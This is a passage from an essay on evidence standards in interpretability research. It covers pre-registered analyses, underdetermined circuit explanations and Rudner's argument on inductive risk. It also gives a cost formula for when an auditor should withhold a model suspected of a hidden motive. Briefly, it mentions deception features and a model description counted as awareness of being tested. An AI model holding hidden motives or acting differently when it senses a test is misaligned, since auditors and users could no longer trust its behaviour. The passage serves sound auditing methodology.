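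Researchers can keep results from influencing their choice of method by planning the analysis before running it. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the researchers recorded a timestamped plan for a replication on a reduced set of analyses before running any of it. The plan specified what would count as replication and what as refutation. When some of the paper's confidence intervals proved unusable, they reported the estimates without intervals and explained why. They did not switch to a new formula, because they criticise choosing a method after seeing the result.

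### The cost of full standards

No one could meet every demand in every paper. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) includes a checklist and acknowledges that perhaps no single paper will satisfy all of it, although earlier work has met each item separately.

Some of the demands take little effort to meet, including running many of the null models. *Dead Salmons* points out that researchers can also use activations they have already saved to estimate how much a result varies. Writing down assumptions takes an afternoon, though Lin and Liu worry that sections listing them could become boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to check for substance.

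Other demands take a lot of work, such as the searches He and colleagues used to rule out smaller sets of heads. Palumbo and colleagues' tests require a complete program for the part of the network being studied, which nobody has for a large language model. The objection is right about these demands, but it supports wording claims more weakly. A researcher who doesn't have the resources to rule out smaller circuits can still say that a certain set of heads is sufficient.

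### Living with more than one explanation

The five proposals require authors to say when other explanations also fit the evidence, but not to show that theirs is the only one that does. Showing uniqueness would be much harder, and because several mechanisms often fit the same evidence, requiring it would rule out most work in the field.

*Verdicts* labels a claim "underdetermined" when the evidence also fits a rival account. Its example is a circuit that completes documentation for computer programs. The circuit might track which variable name belongs to which position, or it might copy whatever appears a fixed distance back. Both accounts fit the patching results. According to *Verdicts*, nobody has yet tested prompts for which the two accounts predict different outputs. A researcher who reports that both accounts fit and names that experiment tells readers more than one who simply chooses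 an account.

How unique a description of the activations must be also depends on what researchers want to do with it. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting inputs into two classes requires very little uniqueness, since many different descriptions separate the classes equally well. Steering requires the right group of directions for a concept, and editing one fact without changing neighbouring facts requires the individual elements.

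### When mistakes are costly

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid considering the consequences of error. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand much more evidence for the claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison than for the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

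This can be put as a formula. Suppose an auditor thinks with probability $p$ that a model has a hidden motive. Holding back a harmless model costs $C_{\text{delay}}$, and releasing a dangerous one costs $C_{\text{harm}}$. Holding it back has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{delay}}}{C_{\text{delay}} + C_{\text{harm}}}$$

If the harm would be 49 times as bad as the delay, the auditor should hold the model back whenever $p$ is above 2%. To release it, the developer would need to be at least 98% sure that it has no such motive. High stakes therefore call for more evidence before someone relies on "this model is safe" and less before someone acts on a warning, so requiring more evidence for every claim would be a mistake. A developer who refuses to investigate a suspicious feature until somebody proves that it represents deception is demanding too much evidence before acting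 on a warning.

A false alarm can also do more harm than a missed problem. If the response to a warning is to retrain the model in a way that makes it less useful, or to accuse a company in public, the warning should meet a higher threshold of evidence.

None of this changes what the evidence shows. At a probability of 10%, the auditor in the example should delay the release but should not announce that the model has a hidden motive. In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey made a general reply to Rudner along these lines, arguing that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to the people who act on them. Rudner had already answered that settling on a probability also means accepting the claim that it is the right one.

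Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's side in 2000 by showing that the consequences of error matter before anyone calculates a probability. One of her cases was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. Someone who fears missing a poison more than needless regulation will tend to count a doubtful slide as a tumour.

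Interpretability also has borderline cases. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a description from Claude Opus 4.6 as awareness of a test, though it mentioned only a benchmark's format. An auditor might include it to avoid missing such awareness, or exclude it to avoid false alarms. It is probably best to report both counts, as Lin and Liu did with their 19 and 26 papers, so that readers can use the one they need.

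*Explanation Multiplicity* proposes a threshold that a regulator could adjust to the stakes. A company that wants to file an interpretability claim would first list all the ways a competent analyst might have done the analysis, with a citation for each choice. It would then run them all and report the largest share that agree on one conclusion. For example, three defensible ablation methods, four scoring methods and five sets of prompts make 60 analyses. If 54 of them agree, the share is 90%, and the company could file the claim where the regulator tolerates 10% disagreement, but not where it tolerates only 5%.

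The rule is practical because the regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct. However, all 60 analyses could share the same mistake, such as labeling a feature "lying" when it fits the topic of lying better than lying itself. Stricter error rates have the same limit. By the formula of He and colleagues, cutting the accepted risk of a false claim from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the minimum number of trials by only about 2.3, since ln 1000 is about 2.3 times ln 20. The extra trials are worth running where the stakes are high, but they don't test whether the feature's label is correct.
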